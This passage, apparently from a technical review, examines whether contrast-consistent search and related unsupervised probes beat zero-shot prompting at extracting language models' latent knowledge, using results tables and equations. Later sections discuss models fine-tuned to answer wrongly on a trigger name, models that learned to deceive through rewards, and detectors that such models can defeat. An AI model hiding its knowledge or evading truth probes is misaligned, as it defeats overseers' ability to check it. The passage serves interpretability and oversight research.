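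Cluster normalisation did not solve the problem of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test of the default, literal and professor prompts on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements. In the Mistral-7B results below, cluster normalisation changed none of the probe figures by more than a point.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72 | 71 | 65 |
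| CRC-TPC | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Supervised ceiling | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised linear classifier did equally well on new questions with all three prompts, so the answers could be extracted just as accurately with the default prompt, but the unsupervised methods failed to find them. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that such methods find whatever is prominent, at least on this model and dataset.

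In the same experiment, CCS was 6 points worse than zero-shot prompting with the default prompt, 2 points better with the literal prompt and 11 points better with the professor prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 2.3 points, while CRC-TPC, which has no consistency loss, beat it by 5.3.

### What would beating zero-shot prompting show about truth?

A gain over zero-shot prompting would show that the hidden states contain information about the correct answers that the model's output doesn't fully use, and that an unsupervised method can find some of it. That may be enough for someone who only wants more correct answers.

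Even if the consistency objective produces the gain, that wouldn't show that the probe tracks truth. On IMDB, a probe could compare the final word with the tone of the review. Burns and colleagues addressed this by training on one dataset and testing on others. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, 0.6 points higher than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A feature specific to reviews could hardly transfer this well, so CCS must often find something that different tasks have in common.

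That common feature could still be what a well-informed person would say. Suppose popular belief is right on 90 of 100 questions and the model's zero-shot answers are right on 80. A probe that follows popular belief will beat zero-shot prompting by 10 points, but it will be wrong on the 10 questions where people are mistaken, which are also where an unsupervised probe would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues argue in their post that the original study gives no evidence that CCS recovers the model's own knowledge instead of the knowledge of some person the model can simulate. We can't tell which it recovers from accuracy on ordinary questions, because both would mostly give the same answers.

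## Does the gain hold on autoregressive models?

The gain held on GPT-J, a 2021 model and the only autoregressive one in the original study. CCS answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. Both scores are low, and researchers soon came to see CCS as weak on autoregressive models. It has since done much better on some newer autoregressive models, but most of the studies that found this ran no zero-shot baseline.

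### How poor was the result on GPT-J?

A linear classifier trained with labels reached 78.1% on the same GPT-J hidden states. CCS therefore closed 26% of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and this supervised ceiling (5.7 of 22.1 points). We can calculate the same figures for the other models that Burns and colleagues included in their mean.

| Model | Type | Share of the gap closed by CCS | CCS's distance below the ceiling |
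|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder-only | −14% | 17.7 points |
| DeBERTa | Encoder-only | 22% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-J | Autoregressive | 26% | 16.4 points |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | 49% | 13.1 points |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder-decoder | 18% | 7.7 points |

GPT-J isn't an outlier on either measure. Only T5 had more of its gap closed, and RoBERTa, which is not autoregressive, fell further below its ceiling. Results from one model aren't enough to show that the autoregressive design is at fault. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* quotes Burns as saying that CCS might work less consistently on autoregressive models, for reasons that he and his co-author did not understand well.

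### Why might the last layer be a bad place to look?

Roger proposed a cause, which he labelled speculative, based on the probe's input. In the original study, that input was the last token's hidden state in the last layer.

In GPT-J, this vector has only one use. Later tokens can draw on what earlier layers computed for a token, but no layer comes after the last one, so its output goes straight into the prediction of the next token. Leaving out a normalisation step, the model computes

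$$P(\text{next token} = w) \propto \exp(u_w^\top h),$$

where $h$ is the last-layer hidden state and $u_w$ is a fixed vector for the token $w$. Training rewards $h$ only for making this prediction accurate.

After the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", the next token might be a full stop or a new line, and the same tokens are likely after "Are cats mammals? No". The middle layers may well compute whether the answer is right, but the last layer can predict a full stop without that information. In Roger's account, an autoregressive model builds up abstractions over its layers and may drop them near the end if they don't help predict the next token.

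UnifiedQA's encoder is different because the decoder generates the answer from the encoder's last-layer hidden states. Information about the right answer is therefore useful in the same layer that the probe reads.

If this account is right, the probe should do worse but zero-shot prompting should be unaffected, because the zero-shot answer comes from the end of the question, where the next token is "Yes" or "No". Yet on GPT-J the probe beat zero-shot prompting by 5.7 points, so any harm to the probe was too small to remove its lead.

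The supervised ceiling of 78.1% also rules out the strongest version of the account, that GPT-J's last layer discarded the information. In a weaker version, which is still possible, the information is present but other features vary more. A supervised probe can find a direction with little variance, but CCS and CRC-TPC tend to miss it.

### What happens when more text follows the answer?

Roger tested the idea by adding a suffix after the answer, so that the last token was no longer "Yes" or "No". The suffixes were a full stop, a confirmation ("That's right!") and a request for a judgment ("Mark for this question:"). For each, he trained CCS on the last layer and on the layer eight before it, which is about layer 20 of 28 in GPT-J and, by his count, layer 14 of 22 in UnifiedQA's encoder. He used the same easy datasets as in his other experiments.

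He plotted the accuracies without listing them, but the pattern is clear from his description:

| Suffix | UnifiedQA, either layer | GPT-J, last layer | GPT-J, eight layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate, best at the last layer | Reference | About the same as the last layer |
| Full stop | No effect | No effect | About the same as the last layer |
| Confirmation or request for a mark | No effect | Sometimes much worse | Better than the last layer |

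Supervised probes on GPT-J's last layer stayed accurate with all the suffixes. Roger said he didn't understand why. The result fits the weaker version of his account, that a suffix makes the information less prominent but doesn't remove it.

One of the suffixes doesn't fit any version of this explanation well, though. After "Mark for this question:", the next token should be a mark, and a right answer should get a good mark. Knowing whether the answer is right should therefore help predict the next token, so the probe should have done better on the last layer, but it did worse. Perhaps GPT-J was too weak to connect marks with correctness, or its last layer mostly held information about how people write marks.

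The original prompts normally ended with the answer, so the condition without a suffix is the relevant one for the published score. In that condition, moving to an earlier layer made hardly any difference. In the original study, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on every second layer of all six models, and Roger reads their plot as showing that GPT-J did very slightly better in the middle layers. A different layer would probably not have raised the 61.7% by much.

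The exception would be if the bug described earlier affected the published run, because it added an end-of-text token after GPT-J's answers, which is in effect a suffix. In training, such a token normally separates unrelated documents, so the text before it is little help in predicting what comes next. If the token acted like Roger's distracting suffixes, the published figure understates what CCS can do on GPT-J, and the true lead over zero-shot prompting was larger. If it acted like a full stop, it made no difference. Roger did not test this suffix or run a zero-shot baseline, so his experiment is evidence about the probe's reliability and only indirectly about the comparison.

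### Can a different objective fix the problem?

In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues looked for the factors behind CCS's poor performance on autoregressive models. They also studied multi-shot context (worked examples placed before the question) and added early-exit baselines, which take a model's answer from an earlier layer. They report in the abstract that they improved CCS on autoregressive models by replicating 2023 work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen, but they do not name the factors there or give the size of the improvement or the effect of the worked examples.

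Even if worked examples helped the probe, they would complicate the comparison because they can also improve the model's own answers. GPT-J's calibrated zero-shot accuracy rose by 3.2 points when Burns and colleagues put just a list of absurd answers before the question.

The method associated with Belrose and Mallen is VINC ("variance, invariance, negative covariance"), which extends CRC-TPC. Suppose we have several wordings of every question. For a direction of length one, let $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts for question $i$ in wording $j$, and let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ be their averages over the wordings. VINC looks for the direction that maximises

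$$\alpha\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar a) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar b)\big] - \beta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(a_{ij}) + \mathrm{Var}_j(b_{ij})\big] - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar a, \bar b).$$

The $\alpha$ term favours directions along which questions differ a lot. The $\beta$ term penalises directions in which the score depends on the question's wording. The $\gamma$ term rewards opposite scores for "Yes" and "No". When there is only one wording, $\beta = 0$, and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the expression becomes $\mathrm{Var}(a - b)$, which is what CRC-TPC maximises. So VINC adds the penalty for wording and lets researchers weight the other two terms separately.

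An example shows what the penalty does. Half the questions have the answer "Yes", and each question has two wordings. When the answer is "Yes", the two texts score as follows along two possible directions. When the answer is "No", all the signs are reversed.

| Direction | Wording 1, "Yes" and "No" texts | Wording 2, "Yes" and "No" texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |
| B | 3 and −3 | 1 and −1 |

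CRC-TPC, trained on both wordings together, ranks B above A because the differences have a variance of 16 along A and an average variance of $(36 + 4)/2 = 20$ along B. VINC first averages over the wordings, which gives 2 and −2 for both directions. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, both directions score 16 before the penalty. The penalty subtracts $2\beta$ from B because its scores depend on the wording, so VINC ranks A above B.

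VINC has a closed-form solution, like the eigenproblem in the section on seeds, so it needs no random starting weights, but its sign is still ambiguous. Laurito and colleagues present VINC as a faster-training alternative to CCS in their CCS-Lib paper, and the software uses it by default.

There is little evidence that the method works better. EleutherAI, where it originated, tested a successor called VINC-S, which adds an optional term for labelled examples. The tests used the models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which were fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, with standardised templates, VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648 with the best settings and 0.611 in the version equivalent to CRC-TPC.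 A simple supervised method that uses the difference between the average true and false hidden states had an AUROC of 0.63.

In EleutherAI's tests, the best settings all included the variance term and left out the negative covariance term, which worsened the results averaged over layers. Penalising dependence on wording helped slightly, if at all. The group called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

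This test may have been unfavourable to any method based on contrast pairs. The fine-tuning trained the models on what to output at the end of the question, but the probes read the models' internal state at the answer, a position the fine-tuning did not cover. EleutherAI reported no zero-shot baseline with these figures, so we can only use them to compare the probes with one another.

### Is CCS more accurate on newer models?

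Accuracy can be high on autoregressive models, as the earlier results on Llama-2-7b (up to 100%) and Llama 3 70B (about 76% on simple statements) show. On GPT-Neo, however, CCS did no better than untrained probes.

The widest survey of layers is in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026). They trained ordinary CCS on every layer of 16 models, using the last token for autoregressive ones. The large models were all autoregressive: three versions of Llama 3 8B and four Gemma models with 2 or 9 billion parameters. The small models were of mixed types, including GPT-2 and DeBERTa. The table shows the share of layers on which the probe reached each accuracy, over the two main datasets.

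| Models | Above 62.5% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2 billion parameters or more) | 52.4% of layers | 28% of layers |
| Small | 19% of layers | 1.6% of layers |

CCS worked well on many of the layers in the large models, but nearly half the layers scored 62.5% or less. Someone without labels would still have to find a good layer. Sadiekh and colleagues averaged ten runs per layer instead of keeping the run with the lowest loss, which may have lowered some of the scores.

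They also compared encoders with decoders (the autoregressive type) and found that median accuracy differed by only 0.9 points, though decoders varied more. The comparison seems to leave out Llama and Gemma, since it covers 102 encoder layers and 102 decoder layers per dataset, which together make up the 204 layers of the small models. Few of those layers reached even 62.5%, so the similar medians may only mean that CCS did badly on both types, rather than that the type of model hardly matters.

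The task also differed from the original one. The probe had to separate safe statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", from harmful ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". A probe could do this partly by detecting a hostile tone. The study included no zero-shot baseline, so we can't use its accuracies to measure the gain.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both from 2024. They read the last token, in the layer where CCS worked best on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The task was to judge, without any written reasoning, whether a given solution was correct. Their companion summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes unsupervised methods' performance on this dataset as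 high under idealised conditions.

The gain fell under less favourable conditions. On Ctrl-Z, where the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced training data, partly because they picked up features such as answer length. On LIAR, a dataset of political claims, most methods identified a claim's political leaning more easily than its accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. These failures resemble those with "Banana" and Alice's opinion in the previous section, but here the distracting features occurred naturally in the data.

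### Does the lead over zero-shot prompting disappear?

The studies that give figures for both methods on ordinary questions don't show that the gain holds on autoregressive models. The gain they report is small and unreliable. On Mistral-7B, the unsupervised probe beat zero-shot prompting on CommonClaim by an average of 2.3 points, but did worse with one of the three prompts. That average lead closes about 20% of the gap to the supervised ceiling, compared with 26% on GPT-J.

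Even the probe's average lead on Mistral-7B may depend on whether the zero-shot baseline was calibrated, which the study doesn't mention. On GPT-J, calibration raised zero-shot accuracy by 2.8 points. A gain of the same size on Mistral-7B would put the probe slightly behind zero-shot prompting on average.

We should also expect the probes' lead to shrink as models get better at answering, as it did from T5 to UnifiedQA. GPT-J's calibrated answers were only 6 points better than guessing, while Mistral-7B's answers were between 65% and 72% correct.

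Canavan and colleagues ran zero-shot prompting on the same questions as CCS and measured AUROC, which avoids the calibration problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. However, two of their choices favour the probe. They picked the layer by its CCS performance on GSM8K, which requires labels, and they gave each unsupervised probe the sign with the higher AUROC. In their conclusions, they discuss how all the methods break down and don't claim that CCS generally beats zero-shot prompting.

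The same study varied the balance of the training set, and this affects the two methods very differently. Zero-shot prompting has no training set, so its ranking stays the same. For the probe, we can use the simple model from the section on scoring, in which the difference between the two texts in a pair is $s_i m + e_i$ and $s_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. If a share $\pi$ of the training questions have the answer "Yes", centring leaves

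$$\mathrm{Var}(s_i) = 4\pi(1-\pi).$$

The variance due to the correct answer, relative to its value in balanced data, is about 0.04 when 99% of the answers are "Yes" and 0 when all of them are. If the correct answer accounts for half the total variance in a balanced set, it accounts for only about 4% in the 99% case, and an unsupervised probe will probably find something else. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets of computer commands that were 50%, 99% and 100% safe, and found that the performance of unsupervised methods often fell further as the balance got worse.

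Unsupervised methods can also work without a probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed an algorithm that labels a dataset without human help by searching for answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It uses the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. They report that it was competitive with training on human labels on TruthfulQA and on judging GSM8K solutions. On such tasks, a probe that beats plain zero-shot prompting may still lose to an unsupervised method that makes better use of the model's outputs.

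## Does the probe do better when the model's own answers are wrong?

In some tests, the probe does much better than the model's own answers. When Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 9.5 points, but CCS's accuracy didn't fall. CCS was also more accurate than the output of models that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers, but it lost most of this advantage when its training data included the prompts that triggered those answers.

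### Why average accuracy can be the wrong test

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* points out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than the model's output, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 yes-no questions right. If their errors are independent, we expect the following:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 64 | 16 |
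| **Probe wrong** | 16 | 4 |

The probe and the output agree on 68 questions, and 94% of those shared answers are correct. They disagree on the other 32, which include 16 of the output's 20 mistakes. Someone could accept the shared answers and check the rest. If the probe made the same mistakes as the output, it would still be 80% accurate but wouldn't help find any of them.

The 4-point gain does not measure this overlap, and it comes from ordinary questions, which gave the models no particular reason to answer falsely. Burns and colleagues were more interested in cases where training rewards false output. Their example is an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players benefit from lying. Such an agent might still represent internally whether it is lying. They did not test CCS on lying models, because they knew of no suitable setup at the time, but they did try to mislead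 ordinary models.

### A prefix of absurd answers

The misleading prefix consists of seven questions with wrong or nonsensical answers. For example, it gives life expectancy in the United States as 10 years and places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Burns and colleagues hoped that a model would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong even if it internally represented the right answer.

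The table gives percentage accuracies without and with the prefix, and the gain of CCS over calibrated zero-shot prompting in points.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | −2.2 → −3.4 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | +2.2 → −0.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | +5.7 → +2.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | +12.7 → +17.2 |
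| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | +1.7 → +12.9 |
| **Mean of these five** | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 | +4.0 → +5.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | −12.9 → −13.2 |

UnifiedQA is the only model whose own answers got much worse, and it accounts for the whole rise in the mean gain. The total gain on the other four models fell from 18.4 to 15.7 points. The median gain also fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0 points.

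The UnifiedQA result is still striking, because the probe's lead on this model had been too small to distinguish from sampling error. The prefix barely changed the supervised ceiling (89.8% to 90.1%), so the correct answers remained easy to extract from the hidden states. Among the simpler unsupervised methods, CRC-BSS rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, while CRC-TPC fell from 78.8% to 76.7% but was still 5.8 points above zero-shot prompting. As with the original gain, most of the benefit doesn't require the consistency loss.

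It is less clear that the prefix made UnifiedQA say things it "knew" to be false. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects. They suggest the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because the prompt no longer resembled the model's training data.

Burns and colleagues also looked at the words UnifiedQA rated most likely on IMDB. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, many of the top words were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. But the model may have been copying the format of the earlier answers, since a number isn't a false answer to a question about a review's sentiment. UnifiedQA still chose the correct label 70.9% of the time, and its accuracy would have fallen below 50% if it had been consistently imitating wrong answers.

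The probe's resistance also depended on which hidden states it used. CCS was unaffected when it used the encoder's hidden states. With the decoder's, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as zero-shot accuracy did. The decoder produces the output, so whatever disturbs the output may well disturb the decoder's hidden states too. Burns and colleagues conclude that layers further from the output are less closely tied to it. Even with the decoder, CCS stayed ahead of zero-shot prompting, and its lead grew from 0.6 to 2.6 points.

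The probe also seems to have had the advantage of training on prompts that already contained the prefix, since the experiment used the same procedure as the main one. CCS could therefore adapt to the prefix, while zero-shot prompting could only adjust its threshold. Training the probe on normal prompts and testing it on prompts with the prefix would show whether it had found something that the prefix doesn't change.

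### Can the probe work when the output is nearly useless?

Burns and colleagues ran another test to check that CCS wasn't just reading the model's output from its last layer. They used DeBERTa without the MNLI fine-tuning, so the model had learned only to fill in missing words. They also moved the label from the end of the prompt to the middle. Each prompt said that the following review expressed a positive (or negative) sentiment, then gave an Amazon review. The probe still read the last token, which was now the end of the review.

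CCS was 93.7% accurate, about the same as with the fine-tuned model and the original prompts. An adapted version of zero-shot prompting reached 71.6%. For each text $x$, this baseline takes the model's output at the last token and computes

$$s(x) = l_{\text{positive}}(x) - l_{\text{negative}}(x),$$

where $l$ is the score the model gives to each word. It then subtracts the result for the text labelled negative from the result for the text labelled positive:

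$$s(x^+) - s(x^-).$$

A high value counts as a "positive" answer. Burns and colleagues calibrated this baseline too.

The difference of 22.1 points is far too large to be sampling error on 400 test questions, but it doesn't measure an advantage over sensible prompting. DeBERTa's training mostly teaches it to reproduce the words that aren't blanked out, so its scores for "positive" and "negative" at the end of a review are a by-product that nobody would use to get an answer. A better baseline would blank out the label in the middle of the prompt and compare the model's scores for the two words there, because DeBERTa was trained to fill in blanks. Burns and colleagues don't report this baseline.

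The adapted baseline is also close to being a probe itself. If we ignore some extra processing before the output, each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so the baseline amounts to

$$(u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}})^\top\big(\phi(x^+) - \phi(x^-)\big),$$

where $u$ is the vector the model uses to score a word. This is a linear probe whose direction comes from the model's vocabulary instead of from training on contrast pairs. Its 71.6% is about what random probes averaged on DeBERTa in the tests by Fry and colleagues, although those used other datasets and prompts.

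The baseline was deliberately weak, which was reasonable for the experiment's original purpose. The experiment shows that CCS can find information that this particular output doesn't reveal. But it covers only one model, one dataset and one prompt, and the output was uninformative rather than systematically wrong.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues created a harder test with quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They fine-tuned eight autoregressive models from 2023, including Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

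Bob's errors follow a rule. In addition problems, he accepts a result if it equals the correct sum with the first digit increased by one. He would accept 22 + 59 = 91, for example, but reject the correct answer, 81. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he answers according to whether it lies east of the prime meridian.

Mallen and colleagues compared CCS and CRC-TPC with five supervised probes. They measured how much of the gap between the model's wrong and correct answers each probe closed:

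$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer when Bob is in the prompt. This probe stands in for the model's own wrong output, and the researchers say using the output directly gives similar results. The ceiling comes from a probe trained to predict the correct answers when Alice is in the prompt. A share above zero therefore means a probe beats the model's own answers, so the experiment is relevant to the comparison with zero-shot prompting.

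| Training prompts | Test prompts | CCS | CRC-TPC | Best supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | 66% | 66% | 89% |
| Alice, easy questions | Bob, hard questions | 54% | 54% | 75% |
| Alice and Bob, all questions | Bob, hard questions | 15% | 36% | Not tested |

On Bob's hard questions, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. Recovering 54% of the gap between them corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. This is a clear improvement on the model's output, but it is below the 0.79 reached by the best supervised probe.

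The last row is closest to how people would use an unsupervised method. Without labels, they usually wouldn't know which prompts produce truthful answers, so they would have to train on all the prompts. CCS then has an AUROC of only about 0.58, even though the researchers used correct answers to choose its sign. CRC-TPC reaches about 0.65. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

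A likely reason is that the mixed training set contains two prominent patterns, the correct answer and the answer the model will give. These match when Alice is in the prompt but often differ when Bob is, and the training objective doesn't favor either one. A supervised probe trained with correct answers on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the information about the correct answer is still present.

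The unsupervised probes also failed when the wording of the questions varied. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when every question used the same template. With ten or more templates, the share fell to −1%, so the probe was no better than the model's wrong output. The share for CRC-TPC fell from 59% to 6%. Supervised logistic regression on the same contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52% and CRC-TPC to 64%.

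One practical advantage of the unsupervised probes was that their performance on Alice's easy questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well. Supervised probes were less predictable, because in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead of the correct answer. A researcher could therefore test an unsupervised probe on questions with known answers to get some idea of how it would do on others.

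There are two reasons to be careful about calling this a victory over prompting. First, several of the templates ask what Bob thinks, so a wrong answer about the world can be a correct answer about Bob. The models are imitating a character rather than deceiving anyone. Second, anyone who knew about the quirk could replace "Bob" with "Alice" and get accuracy close to the ceiling, better than any of the probes, so the probe is only worth using if we don't know what triggers the errors.

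### Does the probe copy a character's mistakes?

The implicit-opinion experiment in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* shows how a probe can go wrong on the questions where we need it. In it, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B followed Alice's wrong answers about companies.

The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt started with three examples, in which Alice classified an album correctly and then two companies incorrectly. A fourth text followed, and each version in the contrast pair ended with one of Alice's two possible answers.

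Half of the texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the texts on other topics, so that this choice couldn't hide systematic errors on companies. The CCS probes remained fairly accurate on the other topics.

Average accuracy could easily hide this failure. The full dataset has 14 topics. If they were equally common, a probe that was wrong about every company and right about everything else would be 93% accurate. It could beat zero-shot prompting on average and still repeat all of Alice's mistakes.

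The result doesn't hold for every model. On the original T5, CCS was only about 60% accurate on texts that weren't about companies, whether or not the prompt included Alice's bias. The probe seems to have learned mostly whether a text was about a company. On the instruction-trained T5-FLAN-XXL, the unsupervised methods were accurate with both prompts.

This experiment shows that an unsupervised probe can repeat errors suggested by the prompt, but not that zero-shot prompting would be safer. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure zero-shot accuracy in it, and in the later Mistral-7B version the biased prompt harmed the output far more than it harmed the probes.

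### What have newer studies found?

In their 2026 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Canavan and colleagues added misleading cues to school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers conclude that highly prominent distractions harm both prompting and probes. These experiments test misleading prompts, though, and they say their work doesn't cover models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

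*MechELK*, a preprint by Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), reports that CCS has an accuracy on quirky models of 76.8% for Llama-3-8B and 81.2% for Llama-3-70B. These figures deserve little weight. The paper credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues, and describes the quirky data as a single set of 1,200 questions, although the original has 12 datasets. Its main claim is an average improvement of 6.2% over CCS, but the improvements in its results table average 9.4 points. The table also has no zero-shot baseline.

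Other recent work on lying models uses different kinds of probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on four open-weight models, using replies labelled as lies or honest answers. Some of these replies come from models instructed to deceive, and it then tests the detectors on other types of lie. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares how a model internally processes the correct and incorrect options, an idea taken from polygraph tests for concealed information. This method needs neither truth labels nor a consistency assumption, but a model trained to hide its recognition of the correct option can defeat it.

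*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a model that learned to deceive through rewards, and cites two groups whose probes had AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374, which means they ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. This raises a problem for any method with a sign ambiguity, though none of it is a test of CCS. Reversing the first probe would raise its AUROC to 0.624, so it does contain some information about the truth. But if we chose the sign on prompts where the model answers honestly, we would have no reason to reverse it on prompts where the model lies.

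## Does the gain survive a better-prompted baseline?

On GPT-J, improving the baseline by calibrating its answers and putting a list of absurd answers before each question cut the probe's lead from 8.5 points to 2.0. Neither step needs labels. On T5, the same two steps increased the lead slightly, from 16.1 points to 17.2. There is much less evidence on stronger forms of prompting, such as worked examples from the same task or written reasoning.

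### How much of the lead does calibration remove?

Calibration raised mean zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, which halved CCS's mean lead. The accuracies Burns and colleagues report give CCS the following leads, in percentage points.

| Model | Lead over uncalibrated zero-shot | Lead over calibrated zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | +9.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | +8.5 | +5.7 |
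| T5 | +16.1 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| **Mean** | +8.4 | +4.0 |
| **Median** | +8.5 | +2.2 |

Calibrating the zero-shot answers cut the probe's median lead by about three quarters, and on RoBERTa it put zero-shot prompting ahead. Calibration only moves the decision threshold, so these improvements came from information that was already in the model's output. A probe that beats uncalibrated answers may therefore owe its lead to a badly placed threshold.

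*Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project by Byun and Baker, repeated part of the comparison with a large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI. CCS beat zero-shot prompting 87.5% to 83.5% on IMDB and 88.9% to 79.4% on Amazon. Byun and Baker don't mention calibrating the zero-shot answers, which added 4.2 points to RoBERTa's average in the original study. The same improvement here would erase the lead on IMDB and shrink it to about 5 points on Amazon.

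Byun and Baker also used the two methods to decide which answers to trust. One filter kept an answer only if the probe's probabilities for the two members of the contrast pair were far enough apart. The other used the gap between the model's own scores. The table shows the largest share of answers each filter could keep while the kept answers stayed 95% accurate.

| Dataset | Filter on the model's scores | Filter on the probe's probabilities |
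|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 37% | 63% |
| Amazon | 32% | 80% |

The advantage is large, and it may be more useful in practice than a few points of accuracy. But a model that favors one label will also have misleading gaps between its scores, so calibration could improve the first filter too. Both filters also needed labels to find the cutoffs that give 95% accuracy.

### Why did a list of absurd answers help GPT-J?

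The misleading prefix raised GPT-J's calibrated zero-shot accuracy by 3.2 points, slightly more than the 2.8 points gained from calibration, and cut CCS's lead from 5.7 points to 2.0. By our earlier rough estimate, a lead that small is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

The prefix contains no information about film reviews or news topics, so it probably helped by showing the format. GPT-J learned to continue many kinds of documents, and a bare prompt doesn't show which kind should follow. Seven questions with short answers make another short answer more likely. This would also explain why Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the answers in the prefix were correct.

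We can't conclude that adding just any context shrinks the gain. Among the other models in the five-model mean, only RoBERTa's zero-shot answers improved, and CCS lost its lead on DeBERTa mainly because CCS got worse. If we give each model whichever of the two prompts suits its zero-shot answers better, the mean baseline rises from 67.2% to 68.1% and the lead of CCS falls to 3.1 points. If we also pick the better prompt for CCS, the lead is 3.8 points. Both choices require labels, and neither changes the overall result much.

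Nobody designed that prefix to help, though. Proper few-shot prompting puts worked examples from the same task before the question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-J up to 40 such examples and measured its calibrated accuracy on 14 classification datasets. It averaged 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with systematically wrong ones. Random labels gave an accuracy about 15 points lower than correct labels.

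Wrong answers were therefore much more harmful here than in the absurd prefix, probably because the wrong labels followed a rule. Within one prompt, every example of a class had the same wrong label, so GPT-J could copy the pattern. A model can't get a rule for mislabelling film reviews from a false statement about life expectancy.

The 65.5% is higher than the 61.7% CCS scored on GPT-J, even though many of Halawi and colleagues' datasets have more than two classes, so guessing is right less often. This suggests that few-shot prompting could beat CCS on this model. The comparison is indirect because only RTE, AG News and DBpedia appear in both studies, and the topic tasks are harder when the model must choose among all the topics.

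Few-shot prompting with correct labels also isn't an unsupervised method. If the baseline can use 40 labelled examples, the fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same 40. The supervised ceiling of 78.1% for GPT-J is too high for this comparison because those probes were trained on about 600 labelled questions per dataset.

### Can we get better answers from an earlier layer?

Early exit is another way to strengthen the baseline. It takes the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. If the middle layers contain better answers than the output does, we might be able to read them without training a probe.

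Halawi and colleagues used a version called the logit lens. In an autoregressive transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, so hidden states from different layers have the same size and roughly the same format. The logit lens therefore takes the step that normally turns the last hidden state into next-token probabilities and applies it to the hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$:

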